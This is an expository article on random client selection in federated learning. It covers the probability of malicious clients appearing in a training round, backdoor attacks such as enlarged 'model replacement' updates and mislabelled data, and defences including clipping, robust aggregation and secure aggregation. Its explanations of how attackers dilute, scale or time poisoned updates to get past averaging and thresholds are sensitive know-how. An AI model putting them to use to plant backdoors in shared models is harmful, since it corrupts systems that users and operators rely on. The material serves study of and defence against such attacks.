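# Random client selection in federated learning and its effect on backdoor attacks and defences

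## How training with a random sample of clients works, and how a backdoor gets in

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, may be a single phone or a whole organisation such as a hospital. A central server sends out the current model, the clients train it on their own data, and the server combines the changes they send back. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term at Google, with phone keyboards and photo apps as the intended uses. Google has since trained its keyboard's next-word prediction this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also mentions Apple's speech recognition for Siri, medical models built across hospitals, and fraud detection across banks.

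The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what they trained on. Someone who controls a few clients can exploit this to plant hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in the shared model. In the largest systems, the server uses only a small sample of clients at a time, usually drawn at random, and the attacker does not know when the clients they control will take part. Researchers disagree about whether this randomness helps attackers or defenders.

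### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. Let $N$ be the number of clients in all and $N_p$ the number that the server selects for one round; the ratio $N_p/N$ is the participation rate. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps:

1. The server selects clients from among those that meet its conditions.
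2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each of them trains the model on its own data.
4. The server collects the results, and may drop the slowest clients once enough have reported.
5. The server changes the shared model by the combined result.

A client's result takes the form of an update, the difference between the model after local training and the model it received. A model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that often run into the millions, and the update holds one number for each. The standard way to combine updates is a weighted average, which Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write in a form that makes the sampling explicit. With $p_k$ for client $k$'s share of the average, it reads:

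$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k \, \Delta_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}$$

Here $w_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of $N_p$ selected clients, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds. The server's learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the model moves; at $\eta = 1$ the server applies the average in full. Both sums run over the selected clients, so the total number of clients, $N$, affects a round only through the draw of $S_t$.

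Suppose the server draws three of ten clients, A, B and C, and one of the model's parameters is currently 0.50. Client A has 100 examples and trains by gradient descent, a series of small changes that each reduce the model's error on some of the client's data. These changes move the parameter to 0.53, then 0.57, then 0.60, so A sends an update of +0.10. Client B has 300 examples, ends at 0.48 and sends −0.02. Client C has 600, ends at 0.54 and sends +0.04. The server weights each update by the client's number of examples, which gives 100 × 0.10 − 300 × 0.02 + 600 × 0.04 = 28, and divides by the total of 1,000 examples to get +0.028. With $\eta = 1$, the parameter becomes 0.528. The other seven clients have no effect on this round, and the next round starts from 0.528 with a new draw.

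McMahan and colleagues changed earlier distributed training mainly by letting each client take several steps before the server averages the clients' models. In their experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

A client can inflate its weight because it reports its own $n_k$. If client A claimed 9,100 examples instead of 100, its share of the average would rise from 10% to 91% and the parameter would be about 0.593. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, therefore gives every update the same weight, $1/N_p$. With equal weights, the three honest updates above average +0.04 and the parameter becomes 0.54. Published experiments use both weightings, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

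### Why only some clients take part

Phones are poorly suited to training models. McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second or less, and an update to a large model can be many megabytes. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a retrospective on Google's systems, explains that a phone trains only when it is idle, suitably charged and on an unmetered network, and that it often drops out before it finishes. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the clients in a round to drop out. *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (Sen, Aparna and colleagues, 2025) also lists limited memory, weak rural connections, clients that currently have no usable data, and clients that join and leave at will.

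Even if every client were available, the server would gain little from using them all in each round. McMahan and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated clients and a model that recognises handwritten digits, counting the rounds needed to reach 99% accuracy. When all clients held similar data and trained in small batches, training took 50 rounds with one client per round, 18 with ten, 18 with fifty and 16 with all hundred. The gain was larger when most clients held only two of the ten digits, with training taking 956 rounds with one client, 206 with ten and 97 with all hundred. But in that case, going from ten clients to a hundred halved the rounds and required nearly five times as many uploads in total. They used a tenth of the clients per round for most of their remaining experiments.

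In deployed systems the fraction is far smaller. Avent and colleagues give typical figures for phones of a million to ten billion devices in all, 50 to 5,000 per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds to train a model. At that scale, they note, a client will probably take part only once, if at all. Google's more recent figures are similar. For a Japanese keyboard model, Daly and colleagues (2026) report 3,000 rounds over 38 days with 6,500 phones in each. During that time 35.5 million phones were available at some point, which puts the participation rate at about one in 5,500. Only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never completed it. (The draw also favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, so it was not purely random.)

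Those figures are for Google's older system, the kind that *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) described for tens of millions of Android devices. In the newer system, which the keyboard now uses in production, phones upload encrypted training data once, and protected hardware on the server does the training. A compromised phone could still falsify its data, but it would no longer compute the update itself. Most research on backdoors assumes the older system.

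A consortium of hospitals or banks, by contrast, usually has 2 to 100 clients, almost all of them available almost all the time, according to Avent and colleagues. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects. In the common procedure they describe, every client trains in every round, and the next round starts only when the server has all the updates. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT* reports that eight German university hospitals trained a heart-scan model in parallel for 20 rounds. Slow sites hold up each round, according to *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a 2026 review, which cites a skin-cancer study whose experiments took several days, partly for this reason.

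When every client takes part in every round, $N_p = N$ and selection involves no chance. The server receives an update from a compromised hospital in all 20 rounds, whereas it may never select a compromised phone. Arguments about random selection therefore apply to phones and similar devices, and to hospitals only if a consortium chooses to sample its members.

### What a backdoor does

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs while working normally on all others. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a road-sign detector that reads ordinary signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed-limit sign. Sun and colleagues imagine a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". The trigger, the feature that sets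 off the behaviour, can be something the attacker adds to the scene, like the sticker, or something honest users produce themselves, like the phrase about the restaurant.

Backdoors are harder to detect than attacks that aim to ruin the model altogether. Routine testing reveals when a model fails at its main task, but a backdoored model passes the same tests because they are unlikely to include the trigger, and the defender does not know what to look for.

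Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. If the detector classifies 90 out of 100 stickered stop signs as speed limits, the rate is 90%. They also track accuracy on ordinary inputs, since a backdoor that lowers it is easier to notice. Finally, they measure persistence, which is how long the backdoor keeps working through rounds without malicious updates. Honest clients' updates can gradually overwrite the backdoor in those rounds. Dao and colleagues test persistence by continuing training for 300 rounds after the attack stops.

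To plant a backdoor, a malicious client trains on a mixture of correct examples and examples with the attacker's labels, then sends its update like any other client. Averaging with the other clients' updates dilutes it. In the earlier example, the parameter starts at 0.50 and the clients have equal weights. Suppose the backdoor requires a value near 0.80. If client A is malicious and sends +0.30, while B and C send −0.02 and +0.04 as before, the parameter reaches only 0.607. If A triples its update to +0.90, the parameter reaches 0.807. An attack called model replacement enlarges the malicious update in this way, which works because the server averages whatever it receives.

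### What the attacker controls

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) sets out a threat model, a description of what the attacker can and cannot do, that later studies largely share. The attacker fully controls one or more clients, such as phones infected with malware, and chooses the data on them and how they train. The attacker can also alter an update before it is sent and change tactics from one round to the next. The attacker does not control the server, its rule for combining updates, or the training of honest clients, and cannot choose when the server selects the compromised clients.

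Dao and colleagues make similar assumptions and state some that other studies leave unspecified. Their malicious clients can cooperate with one another but know neither the honest clients nor the server's rule for combining updates. The server is trustworthy and can read every update unencrypted, but has no clean data of its own to test them on. In their experiments the attacker controls 10% of all clients, which would be a high share in a network of millions of phones.

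If the attacker controls $M$ of the $N$ clients, the malicious fraction is $M/N$. This differs from realised participation, which is the number of malicious updates that enter each round. With 10 malicious clients among 1,000, the malicious fraction is always 1%, but a round of 20 clients will usually contain no malicious clients and occasionally one or two.

Experiments differ in how malicious clients enter a training round. Under random selection, the server draws them like any other clients. Under fixed-frequency selection, the experimenter places one malicious client in every $f$-th round. Under forced selection, all malicious clients take part in every round of an attack period, which lasts only one round in a single-shot experiment. The last two designs save computing time and make results easier to interpret. But they also remove chance from the selection, so a high success rate under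 forced selection measures how well an attack works once its clients are in the round, not how often random selection would put them there.

### The main kinds of defence

Most defences act on the updates as they arrive, and the example with client A's enlarged update of +0.90 shows how some of them work.

In *norm clipping with noise*, the server shrinks any update whose norm (its length as a vector) exceeds a set limit, then adds a little random noise to blur what remains. With a limit of 0.05, client A's update of +0.90 shrinks to +0.05, and before any noise the parameter moves to 0.523 instead of 0.807. Sun and colleagues use this defence.

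*Robust aggregation* replaces the server's average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, which here is +0.04 however large A's update grows. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The theory behind these rules usually allows for Byzantine clients, which may send anything, but requires them to stay below a certain share of the clients in a round. If two of the three clients here were malicious, they could set the median.

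Anomaly filters such as FLAME compare the updates within a round, remove those that differ suspiciously from the majority, and average the rest.

History-based detection methods such as FLDetector compare each client's updates with its own earlier behaviour and flag clients whose updates do not fit. They need repeated updates from the same client, which are hard to get when a phone takes part only once or twice in several thousand rounds.

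A defender can also repair the model after training, without changing the training rounds. For example, the defender can prune parts of the network that stay inactive on ordinary inputs and may hold the backdoor.

### Secure aggregation

All but the last of these defences, in their usual form, require the server to look at individual updates. This conflicts with the privacy federated learning is meant to provide, because an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. In a typical keyboard model, some parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, describe this leak and a cryptographic remedy, secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

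In this method, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates. Suppose the honest updates are again +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04, and the first client in each pair adds the mask. If A and B agree on 5.31, A and C on 2.70, and B and C on 1.15, then A sends 8.11, B sends −4.18 and C sends −3.81. These numbers don't resemble the updates, but they have the same sum, 0.12. The actual protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a masked value looks entirely random. For a weighted average, each client first multiplies its update by its number of examples, and the server also learns the total number of examples.

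If a phone drops out midway, its masks no longer cancel. To handle this, each client in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol splits its secrets into shares and distributes them among the other clients. If enough clients remain, they can use these shares to help the server remove the leftover masks. A second layer of masking protects a client whose update is only late. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. By 2024, according to Daly and colleagues' retrospective, Google was using a more efficient version with thousands of clients per round to train keyboard and text-selection models.

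These protocols require phones to stay online through several exchanges with the server, which has limited their use. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a successor in which each phone submits its data in a single message. Google is introducing it to collect statistics on how well safety features on Android phones work, which is simpler than training a model.

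Secure aggregation hides the attacker's update along with everyone else's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server can neither recognise an abnormal update nor trace it to the client that sent it. A median or an anomaly filter needs the individual updates, so neither can be used when the server sees only their sum. Norm clipping could in principle still work, because a client could prove cryptographically that its update is within the limit without revealing it, but in 2019 Sun and colleagues still regarded doing this efficiently as an open research problem. Dao and colleagues assume a server that sees every client's update, so their results for these defences do not carry over directly to a system that uses secure aggregation.

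There are three competing views of random selection. The first, based largely on Sun and colleagues' experiments, is that it protects the model, because an attacker with few clients is seldom selected and honest training gradually removes the backdoor between attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues take the opposite view, that an attacker needs to be selected only once, because a single enlarged update can install a backdoor that lasts for many rounds. The third view is that random selection weakens the defence, because a round sometimes happens to include more attackers than the combining rule can tolerate, and the server sees too little of any one client to judge it.

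## How many attackers a round draws

All three views depend on how many malicious clients the server draws in a round, and how often. If the draw is uniform, so that every set of $N_p$ clients is equally likely, both depend only on $N$, $N_p$ and $M$.

### The hypergeometric distribution

In the earlier example, the server draws three of ten clients each round. If the attacker controls two of the ten, then of the 120 possible draws, 56 contain no malicious client, 56 contain one and 8 contain both. The attacker is therefore absent from 47% of rounds and holds a majority in 7%.

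The same counting works for any numbers. If $X$ is the number of malicious clients in a round, then

$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{N-M}{N_p-k}}{\binom{N}{N_p}}$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$. The numerator counts the sets that combine $k$ of the $M$ malicious clients with $N_p - k$ of the honest ones, and the denominator counts all possible sets. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which Sun and colleagues use to describe random selection. It assumes that the same clients stay malicious throughout. Some simulations break this assumption: *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) warns that in its own software a client can be honest in one round and malicious in another.

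### The attacker's average share

The server selects each malicious client with probability $N_p/N$, so a round contains $M N_p/N$ of them on average. In an unweighted average each update counts for $1/N_p$. The attacker's expected share of the average is therefore

$$\frac{1}{N_p} \cdot \frac{M N_p}{N} = \frac{M}{N}$$

and $N_p$ cancels out. An attacker with 10% of the clients supplies 10% of the average in the long run, whether the server draws one client per round or all of them.

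Sampling does change the spread around that average. Think of a round as $N_p$ places and write $m$ for $M/N$. Each place holds a malicious client with probability $m$, which gives it a variance of $m(1-m)$. The places are slightly dependent, because a malicious client in one place leaves fewer for the others, and each pair has a covariance of $-m(1-m)/(N-1)$. Adding the $N_p$ variances and the $N_p(N_p-1)$ covariances, then dividing by $N_p^2$, gives the variance of the attacker's share:

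$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{X}{N_p}\right) = \frac{\frac{M}{N}\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)}{N_p} \cdot \frac{N-N_p}{N-1}$$

With 10 malicious clients among 100, the standard deviation of the malicious share of a round's clients is 30 percentage points when the server draws one client, 9 when it draws ten, 3 when it draws fifty and zero when it draws all 100.

Random selection would make no difference on average if the damage were proportional to the attacker's share and added up over the rounds. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found that the number of clients per round had no effect on robustness to attacks that aim to lower a model's overall accuracy, which is close to this case. For selection to matter to a backdoor, something has to break the proportionality, and there are three main candidates.

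Ten malicious updates scattered over a thousand rounds may leave less behind than ten in a row, because the model can forget them. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, point out that random selection keeps attackers out of most rounds and that later honest updates can wipe out even strong backdoors. The model can also recover quickly. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), malicious clients mislabelled one class of images. The model got better at recognising that class when a round drew fewer malicious clients than the round before, and worse when it drew more.

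Without clipping, a lone malicious client can enlarge its update to make up for the dilution, so the attack depends mainly on whether a round contains any attacker. A second attacker adds little. In Sun and colleagues' attack, malicious clients drawn in the same round split the enlarged update between them. With clipping, each malicious client can move the model by at most $1/N_p$ of the clipping limit, so the number of attackers in the round also matters.

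The number of attackers in each round also matters for defences with thresholds. A median over ten updates can withstand three malicious updates in each of two rounds, but it fails if all six arrive in one round and none in the other, although the attacker's average share is 30% in both cases.

### A small system: 100 clients, ten per round

Dao and colleagues use 100 clients and select ten per round for two of their image datasets, and they give the attacker control of 10% of the clients. With $N = 100$, $N_p = 10$ and $M = 10$, a round contains one malicious client on average, and the formula gives the following distribution.

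| Malicious clients in the round | Probability | Expected number in 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0% | 661 |
| 1 | 40.8% | 816 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 403 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 104 |
| 4 | 0.76% | 15 |
| 5 | 0.064% | 1.3 |
| 6 or more | 0.0032% | 0.06 |

The attacker is present in two rounds out of three. Halving the number of malicious clients and doubling the sample barely changes this, because the average is still one malicious client per round. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* calculates 68% for 5 malicious clients and 20 clients sampled per round.

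Many defences require the user to set in advance how many malicious updates to expect. For some of the rules it tests, *SWB-DM* (2026), which proposes a defence for sampled clients, sets this number to the malicious fraction times the sample size, rounded down. Here that gives one, but 26% of rounds contain more than one malicious update.

A harder limit applies at half the round. *FAROS* (2026), another defence, assumes that honest clients are a strict majority of those selected, which fails as soon as five of the ten are malicious. The probability is about 0.00067 per round. If an event has probability $q$ in each round and the draws are independent, it happens at least once in $T$ rounds with probability

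$$1 - (1-q)^T$$

Over 2,000 rounds, the chance of at least one round with five or more malicious clients is about 74%. The chance that attackers form a majority, with at least six of the ten clients, is about 0.003% in a single round and about 6% over 2,000 rounds. Both chances are lower in a shorter attack. Over the 300 rounds of Dao and colleagues' attack window, the chance of at least one round with five or more malicious clients is 18%, and the chance of at least one attacker-majority round is 1%.

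Doubling the number of malicious clients from 10 to 20 doubles their average share of a round, but it raises the probability of an attacker-majority round more than 120-fold, to about 0.0039. The chance of at least one such round in 500 is about 86%.

The odds of an attacker majority fall steeply as the sample grows. If the server draws only one client per round, any malicious client it draws is a majority by itself. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) note in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that, when $M$ of $N$ clients are malicious, the probability of drawing no attackers in $T$ such rounds is $(1-M/N)^T$. At 10% malicious, this drops below 1% after 44 rounds. With 10 malicious clients among 100, an attacker majority becomes impossible once the server draws 20, because a majority would require 11. Allouah and colleagues also derive general bounds on how large a sample must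 be.

The tail is so steep that small mistakes in the calculation matter. The binomial distribution is a common approximation that treats the places in a round as independent. It works well when the sample is a tiny part of the population, but here it gives 0.00015 for an attacker-majority round, more than four times the exact figure. Miscounting the threshold causes a larger error. *FedVal* (2023) estimates how often more than 40% of a round of 30 clients will be malicious if 10% of all clients are. That means at least 13 clients, which has a binomial probability of about 0.000002 per round. The calculation it describes starts at nine clients, where the probability is about 0.002. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of reaching the threshold at least once is about 0.2% for 13 clients and 87% for nine.

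### A large system: ten million phones, 100 per round

Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic system of phones has ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. With $N$ = 10 million, $N_p = 100$ and $M$ = 1,000, the malicious fraction is 0.01%, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for an attacker who fully controls the devices. At their estimate of about $25 per phone, the hardware would cost about $25,000, not counting the work of breaking into the phones, avoiding detection and keeping up with changes to the app. They allow up to 0.1% for an attacker who only tampers with the data on the phones, which is easier. By contrast, the studies of accuracy-lowering attacks they reviewed typically assumed 50 to 100 clients, all taking part in every round, with 20% to 50% malicious.

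A round now contains 0.01 malicious clients on average, so one appears about every 100 rounds. Two appear together in about one round in 20,000. The server selects any given phone about once in 100,000 rounds, which is ten times the length of the longest training runs that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists as typical. In practice, attackers never hold a majority in a round, because that would take at least 51 malicious clients out of 100, and the probability of this has about 175 zeros after the decimal point.

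Over 10,000 rounds, the server still receives about 100 malicious updates, from some 95 different phones, while the attacker's other 905 or so are never selected. Even a run of only 500 rounds has a 99% chance of including at least one malicious update. An attacker with a single phone has a 10% chance of being selected at least once in 10,000 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that some models keep training after release, which gives the attacker further chances for as long as the model is in use.

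### Waiting times

Let $q$ now be the probability that a round contains at least one malicious client. The chance that the next $k$ rounds contain none is $(1-q)^k$, and the average wait for a round that contains one is $1/q$ rounds. Each round is drawn independently, so a long run without malicious clients does not make one more likely to be selected in the next round.

In the small system, the average wait between rounds with an attacker is 1.5 rounds, and the chance of five rounds in a row without one is 0.4%, so a backdoor has almost no time to fade. In the large system, the average wait is about 100 rounds, but half the waits are 70 rounds or shorter and about 5% are longer than 300. Nearly one in ten is 10 rounds or shorter, so malicious updates sometimes arrive close together by chance.

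Fixed-frequency selection removes this variation. To compare it fairly with random selection, Sun and colleagues set the interval to $f = N/(M N_p)$ rounds, which in the large system would mean a malicious update exactly every 100 rounds. Malicious updates arrive at the same average rate as under random selection, but the attacker never benefits from several falling close together, and the backdoor never has to last through an unusually long gap.

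The waiting times also assume that malicious clients are no more available than honest ones. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give a formula for the case where they differ. If malicious clients take part with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$, the attacker's expected share of participants is approximately

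$$\frac{M p_B}{M p_B + (N-M)\,p_H}$$

If the 1,000 compromised phones were available ten times as often as the others, the attacker's share would rise from 0.01% to about 0.1%, and a malicious update would arrive about every ten rounds instead of every hundred.

### A fixed number of clients, or each client independently

So far the server has drawn exactly $N_p$ clients each round. It can instead select each client independently with probability $N_p/N$. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) lists both schemes as standard. Independent selection is also a simple model of phones that join and leave independently.

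The average number of malicious clients stays the same, but the size of the round now varies. With 100 clients and a selection probability of 10%, rounds still average ten clients, with a standard deviation of three, and about 6% of rounds have five or fewer. Maric and Abbas show that once the size is known, the hypergeometric formula applies again, with the actual size in place of $N_p$.

Small rounds are much easier for an attacker to dominate. With 10 malicious clients among 100, the probability that attackers form the majority in a round rises from 0.00003 to 0.00073, and the chance that this happens at least once in 2,000 rounds rises from 6% to 77%. Nearly nine-tenths of the risk comes from rounds with seven clients or fewer. A server could avoid most of this risk by waiting until enough clients have reported.

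The effect is even larger in very small systems. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, simulated 25 clients, five of them malicious. When each client took part with a probability of 10%, attackers gained a majority during the first pass through the training data, and the standard methods collapsed. An early majority is expected at that rate, because an average round has only 2.5 clients and attackers outnumber honest clients in about one round in 13. At a participation rate of 50%, they would do so in about one round in 2,200.

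An attacker's influence also depends on how the server averages the updates. If the server divides by the number of clients that took part, a lone attacker in a round of three has a third of the weight. In the independent sampling schemes that *A General Theory for Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (2021) analyses, the server divides by the planned number instead. With ten planned clients of equal weight, the attacker's update would count for only a tenth, however few others took part. This limits the damage when the server averages updates, but it doesn't help when the server takes their median.

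Independent selection has a privacy advantage over fixed-size selection. When the sample size is fixed, attackers who know how many of their own entries were drawn can work out how many honest ones were. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020), which studies the sampling of data records, finds that attackers' knowledge of their own entries weakens the privacy guarantee under fixed-size sampling but not under independent sampling.

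In the large system, the two schemes are practically the same. The number of clients per round varies by about ten around an average of 100, and a malicious client still appears about once every 100 rounds.

### Two security problems

In the small system, a backdoor gets a fresh malicious update every round or two, so forgetting offers little protection. The main risk from random selection is that the server draws too many attackers in the same round. But the server also selects each client about every ten rounds and has seen 88 of the 100 on average after 20 rounds, so it can keep records on them. *FedLNS* (2026), for example, stores the latest signature of every client it has seen and treats the collection as one large random sample, so the hypergeometric formula applies to it too. The 10 malicious clients can't be a majority of any collection of 20 or more.

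With ten million phones, a round rarely includes more than one attacker, and the same attacker is very unlikely to be selected twice. After 10,000 rounds, the server has selected fewer than 10% of the phones. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) recommends methods that keep a record for each client when organisations train together, because most of them take part in most rounds. For phones, the model's security depends mainly on how much a single update can change the model and how long that change lasts.

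Simulating many clients isn't enough to reproduce the phone case. Dao and colleagues' largest text-prediction task has 83,293 clients and samples 100 per round, but the attacker controls 10% of them, so a round contains ten malicious clients on average and almost always at least one. The probability of an attacker majority is still below one in $10^{24}$ per round, because a majority would require at least 51 malicious clients.

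## The case that random selection protects the model

The argument that random selection protects the model relies largely on the rounds that contain only honest updates. If an attacker controls a thousand phones out of ten million, and the server selects 100 phones at random each round, about 99% of rounds contain only honest updates.

An attacker who can't choose when to act may get a turn at a bad time. Sun and colleagues' version of model replacement assumes the model has almost converged, so that honest updates are small and leave the attacker's enlarged update nearly intact. A phone that the server selects only once may get its turn long before that. Its malicious update then competes with 99 honest ones, and honest training in later rounds pulls the model back. To get turns more often, the attacker would have to take over many more phones.

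Shejwalkar and colleagues argue most directly that client sampling itself makes large phone systems robust, because the server selects so small a fraction of clients that many rounds include no compromised ones. In papers presenting new backdoor attacks, researchers accept part of this argument. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) gives random selection as one reason a federated model is harder to backdoor than a centrally trained one. *DOPA* (2025) lists the attacker's few clients and rare chances to take part among the main obstacles.

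### Random selection compared with a fixed schedule

Sun and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2019. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each, and treated each writer as a client. The server drew 30 clients per round to train a small image-recognition network. The attacker chose 30 writers and tried to make the model classify their 7s, about 300 images, as 1s, regardless of how it classified other people's 7s.

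In the experiments, either 3.3% or 0.33% of the clients were malicious (about 112 or 11 clients). Random selection therefore produced an average of one attacker per round or one per ten rounds, and the fixed-frequency runs matched those rates. Each combination was run twice, once with no limit on the size of malicious updates and once with their norm limited to 10.

Sun and colleagues found that backdoor attacks were about as effective under random client selection as under fixed-frequency selection, which gave the attacker a slight advantage. The number of attackers mattered much more. The backdoor weakened as the malicious fraction of clients fell below about 1%, though that figure is rough because the two fractions they compared differ by a factor of ten. They concluded that an attacker needs many clients for reasonable success.

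The fixed schedule may have done slightly better because it avoids putting extra attackers in the same round, where they add little. With 112 malicious clients and a random draw of 30 per round, the hypergeometric formula gives no attackers in 36% of rounds and two or more in 26%.

### Clipping and a little noise

The same study is the main source for the view that simple defences are enough. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the clipping limit and always sends the largest update it allows. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. They tried limits of 10, 5 and 3 with one attacker in every round. Since the server averages about 30 updates, the attacker could move the model by at most 0.33, 0.17 or 0.10 per round.

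A clipping limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. A limit of 5 was too loose to work alone, but the backdoor weakened when the server also added random noise to each parameter, again with little loss of accuracy. The paper calls this combination weak differential privacy. Full differential privacy also combines clipping and noise, but adds enough noise to guarantee that the model reveals little about any one client. The amount of noise used in the paper is unclear, because the text gives 0.025 as the variance while a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation, which would make the noise about six times weaker.

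None of these defence tests used random selection. Sun and colleagues used the fixed schedule because it is easier to interpret and gives the attacker an advantage. Clipping defeated an attacker who was present in every round, which is in one way a stronger result than the case for random selection requires, but random selection did not contribute to it.

### How many clients an attacker can realistically control

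If an attack's success depends on the fraction of clients that are malicious, the model's protection depends on how large that fraction can be in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the limit at 0.01% for an attacker who fully controls the phones and 0.1% for one who only tampers with their data, which are 100 and 10 times below the 1% mark. They point out that Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so the 25% that some attack studies assume would mean 250 million phones. Someone with that many phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords, committing advertising fraud or spreading ransomware. An insider who gained control of that many phones through the app itself would probably control the server as well, and the usual threat model would no longer apply.

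These limits are expert judgements, drawn from surveys and from discussion at a Google workshop in 2020, and nobody has counted compromised clients. The argument about better uses for the phones assumes an attacker who wants money. The two main papers on this side share a co-author, Peter Kairouz of Google, so they are not fully independent.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which lower a model's overall accuracy. They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients and selected 25 to 50 per round. On handwritten characters with plain averaging, an attacker who fully controlled 0.01% of the clients reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points from 82.3%, and one who tampered with the data of 0.1% reduced it by about 5. Their introduction gives different losses for these cases, 10 and 2 points respectively. With norm clipping or another robust rule, the loss was at most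 about one point.

Their measure of damage suits attacks on overall accuracy better than it suits backdoors. It compares the model's best accuracy in any round with and without the attack. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 selected per round, an attacker is selected about once every 200 rounds, and they report that a single enlarged update is enough to ruin a plainly averaged model. A model that improved for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still be scored on its best earlier accuracy. This is reasonable for untargeted attacks, because an operator would notice the collapse and return to an earlier version. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so the operator would have no reason to go back and would not know which earlier version was clean.

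Shejwalkar and colleagues warn against treating backdoor and untargeted attacks alike. They note in their appendix that simple mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, but has no effect as an untargeted attack even on an undefended system. Their estimate of the fraction of malicious clients also applies to backdoors, since the cost of taking over a phone doesn't depend on what the attacker does with it.

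However, Amir Houmansadr, one of the estimate's authors, later co-wrote *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which limits the estimate to well-protected apps such as Google's keyboard and Siri. An attacker must take over real devices to join these apps, and the paper puts the malicious fraction below 1%. It puts the fraction above 10% in systems that can't keep out fake clients, because one machine can run many emulated phones. These include federated learning on insecure third-party software and among the users of social networks with many fake accounts. Internet-connected cameras and home routers fall in between, since an attacker can buy access to devices that others have already taken over. The paper's experiments are also about untargeted attacks.

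*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) had already warned that one attacker can create many fake clients, known as sybils, each with as much influence as an honest client. Random selection doesn't prevent this, because it picks fake clients in proportion to their number. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep fake clients out, and argue that an operator who can't should fix that before using federated learning.

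### Scarce attackers, small samples and chance

Two other conditions usually accompany random selection: few attackers and few clients per round. The evidence that each of the three protects the model varies in strength.

Of the explanations for this protection, the scarcity of attackers has the most support. Sun and colleagues found that changing the number of attackers tenfold had a large effect, while whether they arrived at random or on schedule mattered little if their average number stayed the same. Later experiments also selected clients at random but made attackers common. Dao and colleagues gave the attacker 10 of 100 clients and found that undefended image models gave the attacker's output for 58% of inputs with a simple fixed trigger, and for all of them with the strongest attack. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, made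 4 of their 20 clients malicious and drew clients at random, arguing that guaranteed selection is unrealistic. Experiments like these select attackers realistically but include a larger share of them than is realistic for a network of phones.

Sampling fewer clients per round helps against attackers who enlarge their updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round makes no difference, with one exception. When the attacker fully controls some clients and the server uses a plain average, larger rounds make the damage worse because they are more likely to include a malicious client. At the 1% malicious fraction used in this test, 22% of rounds with 25 clients include a malicious client, compared with about 40% of rounds with 50 clients and every round if all clients take part.

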